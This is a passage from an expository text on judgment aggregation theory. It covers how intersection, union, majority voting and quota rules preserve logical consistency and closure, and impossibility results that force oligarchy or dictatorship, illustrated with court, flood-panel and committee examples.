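Intersection preserves deductive closure no matter how many premises an implication has, by the same argument as for two premises. If A∩B contains all the premises, so do A and B. Both then contain the conclusion, and so does A∩B. The same holds for any number of judgment sets. Accepting only what everyone accepts therefore always gives a deductively closed set, which is consistent if the individuals are. But this set may contain very little. The three judges agree on none of p, q and p-and-q, for example, so the intersection of their judgment sets is empty.

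Deductively closed sets still form a lattice if we define the join of two sets as the smallest deductively closed set that contains both, instead of their union. On the court's agenda, the join of {p} and {q} is then the whole agenda. This lattice is distributive, and its median for the three judges is the whole agenda, which makes the defendant liable. Counting votes gives a different answer because it forms unions without adding the conclusions that follow from them.

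On other agendas, distributivity fails too. Consider three propositions:

- r: Ann and Bob have the same blood type
- s: Bob and Cal have the same blood type
- t: Ann and Cal have the same blood type

Any two of r, s and t entail the third, so the deductively closed sets are ∅, {r}, {s}, {t} and the whole agenda. Suppose three people hold {r}, {s} and {t} respectively. Intersecting each pair of sets and then joining the results gives ∅, while joining each pair and then intersecting the results gives the whole agenda. These two versions of the median formula agree for order filters, but here they give the smallest and largest closed sets.

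#### Constraints as clauses

We can use the form of the constraints to predict which operations are safe. A *literal* is a proposition or its negation, and a *clause* is a list of literals joined by "or". Here "not a" means only that a is not in the judgment set. The joint-premise implication from a and b to c becomes the clause "not a, or not b, or c". A *Horn clause* contains at most one literal without a negation. Every exclusion is a Horn clause, and so is every implication with one conclusion, however many premises it has.

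The table shows whether an operation always preserves a constraint that all the individuals satisfy. The last column is for majority voting among three people.

| Constraint | Clause | Intersection | Union | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a implies b | not a, or b | yes | yes | yes |
| a and b exclude each other | not a, or not b | yes | no | yes |
| at least one of a and b | a, or b | no | yes | yes |
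| a and b jointly imply c | not a, or not b, or c | yes | no | no |
| a implies that b or c holds | not a, or b, or c | no | yes | no |
| not all of a, b and c | not a, or not b, or not c | yes | no | no |

The last row might describe a committee with money for only two of three projects. If each of three members approves a different pair, each project has two votes, and the majority approves all three. For the row above it, suppose one person accepts a and b, another accepts a and c, and the third accepts nothing. The majority then accepts a but neither b nor c, which violates the constraint.

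Díaz, Kirousis and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmically Efficient Syntactic Characterization of Possibility Domains*, collect the general results behind the table:

- Intersection preserves a collection of admissible judgment sets exactly when Horn clauses can describe the collection.
- Union preserves it exactly when clauses with at most one negated literal can describe it.
- Three-person majority voting preserves it exactly when clauses with at most two literals can describe it.

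They credit the results for intersection and union to Rina Dechter and Judea Pearl, and the result for majority voting to Thomas Schaefer. Schaefer also has a result for the rule that accepts a proposition when an odd number of people accept it. With three people, that rule preserves exactly the collections that clauses with an exclusive "or" can describe.

Intersection preserves Horn clauses by the earlier argument about shared premises. For the converse, *Graph Homomorphisms and Universal Algebra* (2026) starts from a list of clauses with no superfluous literals. Suppose one of these clauses contains two unnegated literals, a and b. Since a is not superfluous, some admissible judgment set satisfies the clause only by containing a. Likewise, another satisfies it only by containing b. Their intersection contains neither a nor b, and since neither set satisfies any other literal in the clause,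 their intersection doesn't either. The intersection therefore violates the clause, so intersection cannot preserve the collection of admissible judgment sets unless every clause in the list is a Horn clause.

Intersection, union and majority voting all worked on order filters because single-premise implications satisfy all three conditions. In the contract case, adding one joint-premise implication to the two single-premise ones is enough to make union and majority voting unsafe.

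### Voting on the legal doctrine

So far we have taken the law as a fixed assumption, which makes liability equivalent to p-and-q. List and Pettit's version, as Mongin reconstructs it, instead treats liability as a separate proposition d and adds the legal doctrine, "d if and only if p and q", to the agenda. All three judges accept the doctrine, so majorities accept p, q, the doctrine and not-d, which are inconsistent together.

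Legal theorists have reason to object to this. Judges do not normally vote on the doctrine, and Mongin asks whether it is a proposition at all, since it might be a rule or a command. Putting everything on one list also removes the distinction between the conditions and the verdict, which was the point of the original paradox. Mongin (2018), in *The Present and Future of Judgement Aggregation Theory*, concludes that legal theorists have little use for the discursive dilemma. One might even suspect that the contradiction arises only because the theory treats the law as one more proposition to vote on.

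That suspicion is mistaken. If we take the doctrine off the agenda and treat it as an assumption that all the judges share, their votes on p, q and d don't change, so the majority still accepts p, q and not-d, which contradicts the assumption. The objection still matters for what a court can do about the problem, because a rule may treat the conditions differently from the verdict and the doctrine.

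In *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and Mongin (2010) mark some propositions on the agenda as premises and require independence only for those. For the rest, they require only that the group accept whatever all its members accept. A court with an odd number of judges can meet both requirements if it takes the doctrine as given, votes by majority on validity and breach, and derives the verdict. It never overrules a unanimous verdict. If every judge finds the defendant liable, every judge accepts both validity and breach, so the court also finds the defendant liable. If the court finds the defendant liable, at least one judge agrees, because the majorities for validity and breach must overlap.

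This protection can fail when there are three premises, because the three majorities need not have a member in common, as the employees' vote on the pay rise showed. If judges do vote on the doctrine, it becomes a third premise. Suppose the plaintiff suffered no loss. Judge A accepts p and q but thinks the law also requires a loss, so she rejects both the doctrine and liability. Judges B and C accept the doctrine, but B denies the breach and C denies that the contract was valid. All three judges find the defendant not liable, but p, q and the doctrine each have two votes, and together they entail liability.

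Dietrich and Mongin show that a different choice of premises can lead the court to reject the legal doctrine. Suppose the judges in the original case vote on p, q and d, and the court derives its view of the doctrine from the results. The court accepts p, q and not-d, so it must conclude that the doctrine is false, although every judge accepts it. More generally, they prove that if the premises have enough logical connections, the only rules that meet both requirements are those under which one person dictates the group's judgments on the premises.

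Dietrich and Mongin also question whether the "if and only if" of classical logic expresses the doctrine properly. In classical logic, such a statement is false only when one side is true and the other is false. A judge who rejects the doctrine and thinks the contract invalid would therefore have to find the defendant liable, since p-and-q is false and d must then be true. They prefer a subjunctive reading, on which the defendant would owe compensation if and only if the contract were valid and the defendant had broken it. A judge can then reject the doctrine without having to reach a particular verdict.

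This reading removes some of the logical connections that lead to dictatorship, but it does not resolve the dilemma for the court in which Judge A rejects the doctrine. Her position is consistent on either reading, and p, q and the doctrine still entail liability. Mongin thinks the best model usually treats the doctrine as a shared assumption and keeps it off the agenda, but he accepts that judges sometimes vote on it. When they do, the premises can still commit the court to a verdict that every judge rejects.

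## Setting acceptance thresholds that respect the logic

Majority voting can lead a group into a contradiction because two majorities may have only one member in common. Requiring more votes for propositions guarantees more overlap among their supporters. In a group of n people, a *quota rule* gives each proposition p a threshold m(p), a whole number from 1 to n, and the group accepts p when at least m(p) people accept it. Thresholds can differ between propositions. Dietrich and List note that many bodies require more votes for a constitutional amendment than for ordinary legislation. Majority voting sets every threshold at the smallest whole number above n/2, and the unanimity rule sets them all at n.

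Suppose the agenda consists of proposition-negation pairs, each person holds a complete and consistent judgment set, and any combination of such sets may occur. Dietrich and List show that the quota rules are then exactly the rules that are independent, anonymous, monotonic and *responsive*. A rule is responsive if, for each proposition, the group accepts it in some profile and does not accept it in another.

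To see why, take any rule with these four properties and any proposition p. By responsiveness, the group accepts p in at least one profile. Let m(p) be the smallest number of supporters p has in any such profile. By independence and anonymity, only the number of supporters matters, so the group accepts p whenever exactly m(p) people do. By monotonicity, it also accepts p when more people do. The number m(p) cannot be 0, because the group would then accept p in every profile. Dropping responsiveness adds only rules that always accept or never accept some proposition.

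### The four conditions

Let Z be a minimal inconsistent set of propositions from the agenda, and let k be the number of propositions in Z. Dietrich and List prove that a quota rule is

- *complete* exactly when m(p) + m(not-p) ≤ n + 1 for every pair p, not-p
- *weakly consistent* exactly when m(p) + m(not-p) > n for every such pair
- *consistent* exactly when, for every Z, the thresholds of its members add up to more than n(k − 1)
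- *deductively closed* exactly when, for every Z and every member s of Z, the thresholds of the other members add up to at least n(k − 2) + m(not-s)

The first two conditions come from counting votes on a single question. If p just misses its threshold, it has m(p) − 1 supporters, and the other n − m(p) + 1 people accept not-p. A complete rule must then accept not-p, so m(not-p) can be at most n − m(p) + 1. If p just reaches its threshold, n − m(p) people accept not-p. A weakly consistent rule must not accept not-p as well, so m(not-p) must be greater than n − m(p). Together the conditions give m(p) + m(not-p) = n + 1. For example, if a group of ten needs eight votes to accept p, it must accept not-p on three votes to get exactly one answer to every question.

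The closure condition looks complicated because it covers every entailment on the agenda at once. The other members of Z entail not-s, so the condition limits how high the threshold for not-s can be.

### Counting the people who accept every premise

Suppose ten engineers must judge three propositions about a town beside a river:

- p: the river will rise above four metres
- q: the levee is less than four metres high
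- r: the town will flood

They all assume that the town floods if water passes over the levee, which means p and q together entail r. The town could also flood after heavy rain, so r entails neither p nor q.

If p and q each have a threshold of 8 and the panel accepts both, at most two engineers reject p and at most two reject q. At least six therefore accept both, and all six accept r. If r's threshold is 6 or less, the panel accepts r too. In general, at least m(p) + m(q) − n people accept both premises, so closure requires

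m(r) ≤ m(p) + m(q) − n

A threshold of 7 for r would be too high. Two engineers might reject p and r but accept q, two others might reject q and r but accept p, and the remaining six might accept all three. The panel would then accept p and q with eight votes each, but not r, which would have only six.

Each further premise lowers the limit on the conclusion's threshold, because it may have dissenters of its own. If every premise has a threshold of 8, the conclusion's threshold can be at most 4 with three premises and at most 2 with four. With five premises, each engineer could reject one and still leave no premise with more than two dissenters. The panel would then accept all five premises even though no engineer accepted them all, so no threshold for the conclusion would be low enough.

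When a conclusion follows from a single premise, everyone who accepts the premise also accepts the conclusion, so it is enough for the conclusion's threshold to be no higher than the premise's, as with order filters.

The consistency condition comes from a similar count. For any minimal inconsistent set Z, each of the n people rejects at least one member, so there are at least n rejections in total. The group can accept a proposition p only if at most n − m(p) people reject it. If these allowances add up to less than n across Z, the group cannot accept every member. If they add up to n or more, we can choose one member of Z for each person to reject without exceeding any allowance. Because Z is minimal, each person can consistently accept the rest, and the group then accepts every member of Z. This condition restates Nehring and Puppe's Intersection Property, which concerns winning coalitions,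 in terms of vote counts.

The flood panel can satisfy all four conditions with thresholds of 8, 8 and 6 for p, q and r, and 3, 3 and 5 for not-p, not-q and not-r. Each pair of thresholds adds up to 11, as required. The set {p, q, not-r} also yields two other entailments: p and not-r entail not-q, and q and not-r entail not-p. In both cases, the threshold for the conclusion can be at most 8 + 5 − 10 = 3, and the panel has set it at 3.

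A quota rule can therefore give complete and consistent judgments even when there is a joint-premise implication. But the rule for this panel treats the two sides of each question differently. At least eight engineers must agree before the panel says that the river will rise above four metres, but three are enough to make it deny this.

### One threshold for every proposition

A group can avoid this asymmetry by using the same threshold m for every proposition. The consistency condition for a set of k propositions then becomes km > n(k − 1), or m > n − n/k. Larger sets impose stricter limits, so only the largest matters. If z is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set on the agenda, the rule is consistent exactly when

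m > n − n/z

The closure condition is much harder to meet. When two premises are needed, it requires m ≤ 2m − n, so m must be at least n. Adding more premises gives the same result. A common threshold therefore guarantees closure only if it is n or if z is at most 2.

For a group of 100 people, the smallest common thresholds are:

| Largest minimal inconsistent set (z) | Consistency | Consistency and closure |
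|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 51 |
| 3 | 67 | 100 |
| 4 | 76 | 100 |
| 5 | 81 | 100 |

A threshold of 66 votes is too low when z is 3. If the 100 people split into groups of 34, 33 and 33, and each group rejects a different member of a minimal inconsistent set of three propositions, then each proposition has 66 or 67 supporters, so all three would pass.

None of the rules in the table is complete. Completeness requires 2m ≤ n + 1, so with 100 people the threshold can be at most 50. With 101 people, a threshold of 51 is complete, and it is also consistent if z is 2. Under any higher common threshold, some combinations of votes leave the group with no view on a question.

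The bound also explains why a fourth judge prevented a contradiction in the contract case. A majority of four is three, which exceeds 4 − 4/3, so a four-member court cannot contradict itself on an agenda where z is 3. In a group of two, a majority is both members, so majority voting is consistent on every agenda. For all other group sizes, it is guaranteed to be consistent only if z is at most 2.

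Dietrich and List also use the bound to recover an older result about preferences, due to Craven (1971) and Ferejohn and Grether (1974). If people rank k options, the largest minimal inconsistent sets are cycles of k comparisons, like the earlier majority cycle among x, y and z. Accepting a comparison only when more than n − n/k people support it therefore rules out cycles. In the earlier example, two of the three voters supported each comparison, so requiring more than two thirds support would have blocked the cycle.

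### Why a supermajority can leave out consequences

Suppose a court of 100 judges needs 67 votes to accept any proposition in the contract case. Thirty-four judges accept both that the contract was valid and that the defendant breached it. Another 33 accept only validity, and the last 33 accept only the breach. Each condition has 67 votes, so the court accepts both. Liability has only 34 votes and its denial has 66, so the court accepts neither. Its judgment set is consistent, but it lacks liability, which follows from what the court has accepted.

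Closure requires more overlap among the judges than consistency does. One judge who accepts both conditions is enough to show that the court's findings can all be true together, but the court needs 67 such judges to accept liability under the common threshold. Even with a threshold of 99, one judge might reject validity and another might reject the breach, so that both conditions pass with 99 votes and liability fails with 98. List and colleagues draw the same distinction in their work on vagueness and find that only a quota of 100% guarantees closure.

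The court could add whatever its findings entail. This would not create a contradiction, because a consistent set remains consistent when its consequences are added. But the court would then hold the defendant liable even though only 34 of its 100 judges support that verdict. It would also give up independence, since the verdict would depend on the votes about validity and breach as well as the vote about liability.

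A low threshold can ensure that the propositions a group leaves out can all be false together. List and colleagues show that this holds if the group accepts every proposition supported by at least a fraction 1/z of its members. In the contract case, at least one of three things must be true: the contract was invalid, there was no breach, or the defendant is liable. Every judge accepts at least one of these propositions, so with 100 judges at least one proposition gets 34 or more votes, and a court with a threshold of 34 never leaves out all three. Such a rule may accept both a proposition and its negation, so it is better suited to listing the possibilities a group takes seriously than to stating what the group believes.

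### The conjunction agenda

Different thresholds for different propositions helped the flood panel, but they help the court much less. Its agenda contains p, q, p-and-q and their negations. Closure requires

m(p-and-q) ≤ m(p) + m(q) − n

because p and q together entail the conjunction. But the conjunction also entails p, so m(p) ≤ m(p-and-q). Combining the two gives m(p) ≤ m(p) + m(q) − n, and therefore m(q) ≥ n. The same argument with p and q exchanged gives m(p) ≥ n. Since no threshold can exceed n, both equal n, and so does the threshold for the conjunction.

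The court must therefore be unanimous to accept validity, breach or liability. The flood panel avoided this because r could be true without p or q, so lowering the threshold for r did not force the panel to lower the thresholds for the premises. For the court, a lower threshold for liability would require lower thresholds for validity and breach, which would make it harder to guarantee that enough judges accept both.

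The thresholds for the negations are less restricted. Denying either condition implies denying liability, so m(not-(p-and-q)) cannot exceed m(not-p) or m(not-q). Also, p and not-(p-and-q) together entail not-q. Since accepting p requires unanimity, closure requires that m(not-q) not exceed m(not-(p-and-q)), and the same holds for m(not-p). All three negations must therefore share one threshold t, but t can be any number from 1 to n.

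For the three judges in the original contract case, the choice of t affects the court's judgment as follows:

| Threshold for the negations (t) | What the court accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | no valid contract, no breach, no liability |
| 2 | no liability |
| 3 | nothing |

All three results are consistent and closed, but only t = 1 guarantees a complete judgment set for every profile. This threshold has a serious drawback, because the court declares that there was neither a valid contract nor a breach, although two of the three judges accept each condition and no judge rejects both.

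Dietrich and List obtain these extreme thresholds for an agenda with the conditional "if a then b" and call the resulting rule "questionable". The conditional's negation is the conjunction a-and-not-b, so renaming the propositions turns one agenda into the other. The same is true of an agenda with a disjunction, because denying p-or-q means accepting both not-p and not-q. With a disjunction, the group needs unanimity to accept any of the negations.

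On some agendas, no quota rule is both complete and consistent. One example is the agenda of whether each pair among Ann, Bob and Cal shares a Rhesus type, which is either positive or negative. Any two matches entail the third, which forces a threshold of n for accepting any match. Because there are only two types, two mismatches also entail a match. The threshold for that match is n, so the thresholds for the two mismatches must add up to at least 2n, which means each must be n. But a complete rule needs the thresholds for a match and the corresponding mismatch to add up to at most n + 1, which is impossible when n is at least 2. Dietrich and List prove the result for a logically equivalent agenda containing a, b and "b if and only if a".

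### Checking thresholds without checking every vote

Without these conditions, we would have to test a quota rule on every profile. On the conjunction agenda, each judge can hold any of four complete and consistent judgment sets, so ten judges can produce 4^10, or 1,048,576, profiles. The result of a quota rule doesn't depend on which judge holds which set, so it is enough to consider how many judges hold each one, but that still leaves 176,851 cases for 100 judges.

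The agenda determines which inequalities apply, and their number does not change with the number of voters. The conjunction agenda has six minimal inconsistent sets: three pairs of a proposition and its negation, {p-and-q, not-p}, {p-and-q, not-q}, and {p, q, not-(p-and-q)}. Six inequalities therefore determine whether a quota rule is consistent. Closure requires seven more, excluding those that compare a threshold with itself.

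The inequalities also make suitable thresholds easier to find. With 100 people and six propositions, there are 100^6, or a trillion, possible quota rules. Instead of checking each one, Dietrich and List treat the search as a linear programming problem, in which efficient methods can find numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. However, the thresholds must be whole numbers, which ordinary linear programming does not guarantee.

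All this assumes that we know the minimal inconsistent sets, which can be hard to find when the propositions are complicated. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* shows that even deciding whether z is at most some fixed number belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than testing whether a logical formula can be true. It is hard because one must check whether every inconsistent set of propositions contains a small inconsistent subset.

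Majority voting requires z to be at most 2, and the difficulty of checking this depends more on the number of propositions in the agenda than on their length. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Agenda Safety in Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, de Haan and Szeider, 2016) proves that limiting the length of the formulas does not make the check easy. If the agenda is small, however, a computer can do it with a limited number of calls to a satisfiability solver, a program that tests whether a formula can be true. The number of calls may grow exponentially with the number of propositions, but it does not depend on their length. A court with a handful of propositions can therefore check its agenda once and reuse the result for every later vote on the same propositions.

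## Why closure leads to oligarchy and completeness to dictatorship

A quota rule gives everyone an equal vote. A group that cannot find acceptable thresholds might instead give some members more votes, or accept a proposition only when a particular mix of members supports it. Several impossibility theorems show that such changes help little on many agendas if the group judges each proposition separately.

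List and Pettit proved the first of these theorems in the 2002 paper that introduced their formal model. They showed that no rule can satisfy all of the following conditions when a group of two or more people has an agenda that includes p, q, p-and-q and their negations. The rule must work for every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets (*universal domain*), and its results must also be complete and consistent. It must be anonymous and *systematic*. Systematicity is stronger than independence because it requires the group to treat all propositions alike. If p has the same supporters in one profile as q has in another, the group must accept both or neither.

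Their proof uses the fact that, under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members support it. If the group has an even number of members, half may accept p-and-q while the other half accept its negation. The group must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. In the three-person contract case, p, q and not-(p-and-q) have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If it accepts none, it must accept not-p along with p-and-q to be complete, which is also a contradiction. The argument extends to larger odd numbers by adding judges in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so their totals remain equal.

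The theorem depends on treating a proposition and its negation alike. On the same agenda, the court could require unanimity for p, q and p-and-q but only one vote for each negation. As the quota conditions showed, this rule is complete, consistent, anonymous and independent. The only condition of the theorem it violates is systematicity, whereas a dictatorship violates anonymity. List and Pettit acknowledge that systematicity is demanding and ask whether the result would still hold if the group had to treat alike only propositions with the same logical form.

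List and Pettit's result resembles a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow proved that no rule for combining preference rankings of three or more options satisfies a few mild conditions at once. List and Pettit later compared the two theorems and found that neither follows straightforwardly from the other. Arrow only rules out dictators, which is weaker than requiring anonymity, and he allows a group to treat different pairs of options differently. But unlike List and Pettit, he requires the group to follow unanimous preferences.

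### Letting the group leave questions open

The unanimity rule satisfies all of List and Pettit's conditions except completeness, so completeness is a natural condition to give up. Gärdenfors (2006), in *A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences*, calls completeness "strong and unnatural". He argues that if nobody has an opinion on a question, the group has no reason to settle it.

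Gärdenfors lets individuals submit any consistent and deductively closed judgment set, even an incomplete one. The group's judgment set must also be consistent and closed, and it must include whatever everyone accepts. He also weakens independence by letting the group's judgment on p depend on who accepts not-p as well as on who accepts p, so a person who denies p can count differently from one who is silent.

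For finite groups, he proves that every such rule is oligarchic in a weak sense: there is a smallest set of people such that the group accepts everything they all accept. If the rule is anonymous, this set contains everyone. The oligarchy is weak because the group may also accept propositions on which the oligarchs disagree. The court's rule, which requires unanimity for p but only one vote for not-p, is a weak oligarchy of all the judges. The court accepts whatever they all accept, but it also accepts not-p when only one judge does.

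Gärdenfors requires an infinite agenda. For every proposition x that is neither a tautology nor a contradiction, the agenda must contain a proposition y that is logically independent of x, meaning that neither y nor not-y settles whether x is true. He shows that this is equivalent to saying that every proposition except the contradiction follows from a strictly stronger one. He defends the assumption as an idealisation of a society's freedom to introduce new arguments, but no court has such an agenda.

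In *Judgment aggregation without full rationality* (2006, journal version 2008), Dietrich and List prove a stronger result that also covers finite agendas. Individuals submit complete and consistent judgment sets, while the group's judgment set need only be closed. The rule must be independent, and it must adopt any judgment set that everyone shares. If the agenda has enough logical connections, including chains of entailment from any proposition to any other, the only such rules are oligarchies in the strong sense that the group accepts exactly what all the oligarchs accept. The group is then consistent without this being assumed, because any given oligarch holds all of its judgments and is consistent.

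The court's original agenda lacks some of these chains, which is why the court can treat negations differently. But Dietrich and List's second theorem, for systematic rules, requires fewer connections and does apply to the court. It implies that the court must be an oligarchy if it treats all propositions alike and its judgments are closed. Both theorems also hold when individuals may submit incomplete judgment sets, as long as these are consistent and closed. In that case, Gärdenfors's weaker form of independence is enough.

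The same pattern appears in other problems. Suppose a group ranks three or more options and may leave some pairs unranked. Under the conditions of the first theorem, it must rank x above y exactly when all the oligarchs do. Allan Gibbard proved a closely related result about preferences in 1969. Dietrich and List also consider a problem that Asa Kasher and Ariel Rubinstein posed in 1997, in which the members of a population judge which of them belong to a certain social group. Everyone agrees that at least one person belongs and at least one does not. If the population has three or more people, it must count as members those whom all the oligarchs count as members, exclude those whom all the oligarchs exclude, and leave everyone else's status open.

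Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman independently proved closely related results, and both teams presented their work at the same Yale workshop in September 2006. In *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (2010), Dokow and Holzman describe a problem by listing which combinations of yes and no answers to several questions are feasible. They extend this model in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions* (2010) to let people abstain on some questions. The same structural conditions that lead to dictatorship without abstentions lead to oligarchy, in which every member of a committee has a veto, when abstentions are allowed.

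### From winning coalitions to an oligarchy

List and colleagues outline a proof for agendas that are *Boolean algebras*, meaning that they contain the negation of every proposition on them and the conjunction of every two. Suppose the court expands its agenda to include everything it can build from p and q with "not" and "and". The propositions p and q have four possible combinations of truth values, and each proposition on the agenda corresponds to the set of combinations that make it true. The agenda therefore has 2^4 = 16 propositions, counting equivalent sentences as one. Judges cannot disagree about the tautology or the contradiction, so the steps below concern only the other 14.

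As in Dietrich and List's theorem, each judge submits a complete and consistent judgment set. The court's rule is independent, its results are deductively closed, and it adopts any judgment set that all the judges share.

**By independence, every proposition has a list of winning coalitions.** The coalition of all judges wins for every proposition, because the court accepts whatever all the judges accept. The empty coalition never wins, because if all the judges hold the same judgment set and it does not contain p, the court must adopt that set and so cannot accept p.

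**The same coalitions win for every proposition.** Suppose a coalition wins for p. Let its members accept both p and q, and let everyone else reject both. All the judges then accept "p if and only if q", so the court does too. The court also accepts p, so by closure it must accept q. Only the coalition's members accept q, so the coalition wins for q.

The same argument works for any two propositions that can both be true and can both be false. Other pairs need an intermediate step. For example, p and not-p can never both be true, but we can go from p to q and then from q to not-p. A coalition that wins for p therefore also wins for not-p. This argument doesn't work on the court's original agenda, which lacks "p if and only if q", and there the court can make p harder to accept than not-p.

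**Adding people to a winning coalition produces another winning coalition.** Herzberg (2009) proves this in *Judgment Aggregators and Boolean Algebra Homomorphisms* with a single profile, in which a larger coalition contains a winning one. Members of the smaller coalition accept both p and q, the other members of the larger coalition accept p but not q, and everyone else accepts q but not p. The supporters of p-and-q are exactly the smaller coalition, so the court accepts p-and-q. By closure it also accepts p, whose supporters are exactly the larger coalition.

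**The overlap of two winning coalitions is a winning coalition.** Suppose a court has five judges, and that judges A, B and C form a winning coalition, as do judges C, D and E. Consider this profile:

| | p | q | p-and-q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | no |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge D | no | yes | no |
| Judge E | no | yes | no |

The court accepts p because A, B and C do, and it accepts q because C, D and E do. Closure then requires it to accept p-and-q, which only Judge C accepts. Judge C alone is therefore a winning coalition for p-and-q, and hence for every proposition. More generally, for any two winning coalitions, if exactly the members of the first accept p and exactly the members of the second accept q, then exactly the people in both accept p-and-q.

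This rules out majority voting. If any three of the five judges could win, then by the argument above Judge C could win alone. Judge A could also win alone, because A is the only judge in both {A, B, C} and {A, D, E}. The coalitions {A} and {C} have no members in common, so the empty coalition would win too, which is impossible.

**There is one smallest winning coalition.** A finite group has only finitely many coalitions, so the overlap of all the winning ones also wins. This overlap is not empty, because the empty coalition never wins. A coalition wins exactly when it contains this smallest one, so the court accepts a proposition exactly when all members of the smallest coalition, the oligarchs, accept it.

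A complete court can have only one oligarch, who is then a dictator. Each judge accepts either p or not-p, and a complete court must do the same however the judges divide. But the court accepts a proposition only if all the oligarchs accept it. If there were two or more oligarchs, they could disagree about p, and the court would then accept neither p nor not-p.

Gärdenfors proves the overlap step in a different way that requires an infinite agenda. He takes two winning coalitions whose common members all accept some proposition x, and a proposition y that is logically independent of x. He supposes that members of only the first coalition accept y and members of only the second accept not-y. Everyone in the first coalition therefore accepts "y or x", and everyone in the second accepts "not-y or x". The group accepts both, and together they entail x. Because the argument must work for every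 x, the agenda must contain an independent y for each one. Dietrich and List avoid this by first showing that the winning coalitions are the same for every proposition, so they need to prove the overlap step only once.

The proof depends on how a court would vote in many hypothetical cases, but a court decides one case at a time. List and colleagues address this with a version for a single profile, which replaces independence with the condition that the group treats two propositions alike if they have the same supporters. If the group's judgment set is also consistent and closed, it must again consist of the propositions that everyone in some fixed set of people accepts. In the original contract case, a court that accepts both p and q must then be following Judge A, the only judge who accepts both.

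### The price of unanimity

Under an oligarchy, the judgments of anyone outside the ruling group never make a difference. List and colleagues exclude this with *sensitivity*, the condition that each person can change the group's judgment set in at least one profile by changing their own. Only the oligarchy that includes everybody satisfies this condition. Unanimity is therefore the only independent rule that gives closed results, preserves unanimous judgment sets and is sensitive to everyone. Requiring anonymity instead would lead to the same rule, since any smaller oligarchy treats its members differently from everyone else.

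If the group must also be complete, only dictatorships remain, and they ignore everyone but the dictator, so no rule satisfies all these conditions. List and colleagues also reach this conclusion by replacing closure with a mirror-image condition, which requires the group to leave out any proposition whose negation follows from the negations of the propositions it leaves out. With the other conditions unchanged, the only possible rule is union, which accepts whatever at least one person accepts. Complete and consistent judgment sets satisfy both closure and its mirror image, so the rule would have to be both unanimity and union, which is impossible with more than one person.

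Unanimity can leave many questions open. The court's expanded agenda contains seven questions, each asking whether to accept a proposition or its negation. (The eighth pair consists of the tautology and the contradiction.) The number that the court settles depends only on how many different judgment sets its members hold:

| Different judgment sets among the judges | Questions settled | Questions left open |
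|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 |

So a single dissenter on a court of 100 judges is enough to leave four of the seven questions open. In the contract case, the judges hold three different judgment sets, and they settle only whether p-or-q is true. The court declares that the contract was valid or the conduct would have breached it, but does not say which.

List and Pettit warn that most groups requiring such broad agreement would be in "a state of suspended animation". A smaller oligarchy would often settle more questions, because fewer people could disagree, but it would ignore more of the group. Gärdenfors considers unanimity the only acceptable oligarchy for a democracy and discusses the hope that public debate might bring people's views closer together. On the court's agenda, reducing three views to two would settle only two more questions.

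### Filters of coalitions

Mathematicians describe the coalition proof by saying that the winning coalitions form a *filter*. A collection of coalitions is a filter if it has these properties:

- It contains the whole group but not the empty coalition.
- If it contains a coalition, it also contains every larger coalition that includes it.
- If it contains two coalitions, it also contains their overlap.

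A filter of coalitions differs from an order filter, which is a set of propositions that only has to contain whatever its members imply individually. The majorities of a five-member court satisfy the first two properties of a filter of coalitions but not the third, since two majorities may share only one judge. The winning coalitions of a committee rule need not have the third property either.

A filter is an *ultrafilter* if, for every coalition, it contains either that coalition or the coalition of everyone else. The winning coalitions of a complete group have this property. In a finite group, every filter consists of all the coalitions that contain some fixed set of people, and for an ultrafilter that set has one member.

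Herzberg explains that filters are so useful here because operations on propositions match operations on coalitions. In any profile of complete and consistent judgment sets, the supporters of p-and-q are the overlap of p's supporters and q's supporters, the supporters of p-or-q are the union of those two groups, and the supporters of not-p are everyone who doesn't support p.

We can label each coalition 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. If a systematic rule is complete and consistent, these labels behave like truth values. The overlap of two coalitions gets a 1 exactly when both coalitions do, their union gets a 1 exactly when at least one does, and the people outside a coalition get the opposite label to the coalition. Because the labelling preserves these operations, it is a *homomorphism* of Boolean algebras, and the winning coalitions form an ultrafilter.

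Two labels are not enough for an incomplete group. If A and B are the oligarchs, neither wins alone but they win together, so the union of two losing coalitions can win. Herzberg solves this by giving two coalitions the same label if they have the same members within some winning coalition. In this example there are four labels, for coalitions that contain both oligarchs, only A, only B, or neither. These labels again form a Boolean algebra, and the group accepts a proposition when the coalition supporting it has the label for "both".

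This approach also requires a weaker assumption than unanimity preservation. For systematic rules with closed results, Herzberg assumes only that the rule neither always returns the empty set nor always returns the whole agenda.

### Infinite groups

The coalition proof needs a finite group only to find a smallest winning coalition. Infinite groups matter to List and colleagues because the "people" in their groups are rival ways of making a vague word precise. For example, there could be infinitely many places to draw the line between a heap and a collection too small to be one.

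Suppose an infinite group accepts a proposition when all but finitely many of its members do. Its judgments are closed under conjunction, because if only finitely many people reject p and only finitely many reject q, then only finitely many reject p-and-q. But the group has no smallest winning coalition, since any winning coalition still wins after losing one member. As Gärdenfors also notes, this rule satisfies his conditions without being an oligarchy.

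Under this rule, no individual can change the result. List and colleagues prove that unanimity is still the only rule under which everyone matters. Suppose some winning coalition S does not include Ann, but Ann can turn a losing coalition T into a winning one by joining it. The overlap of S with the enlarged coalition must also win. This overlap does not include Ann, so all its members were already in T, and T must have been winning before she joined, which contradicts the assumption that it was losing. Ann can therefore matter only if she belongs to every winning coalition. If everyone matters, the only winning coalition is the whole group.

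The dictatorship theorem, by contrast, fails for infinite groups. Some ultrafilters on an infinite set contain no smallest coalition, and each of them defines a complete and consistent rule without a dictator. Herzberg (2008), in *Judgment aggregation functions and ultraproducts*, shows that ultrafilters correspond one-to-one to systematic rules that respect unanimity. But the rules without a dictator are of little practical use. Mathematicians can use the axiom of choice to prove that their ultrafilters exist, but cannot construct one explicitly, so nobody could tell the group which coalitions win.

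### Relaxing unanimity or closure

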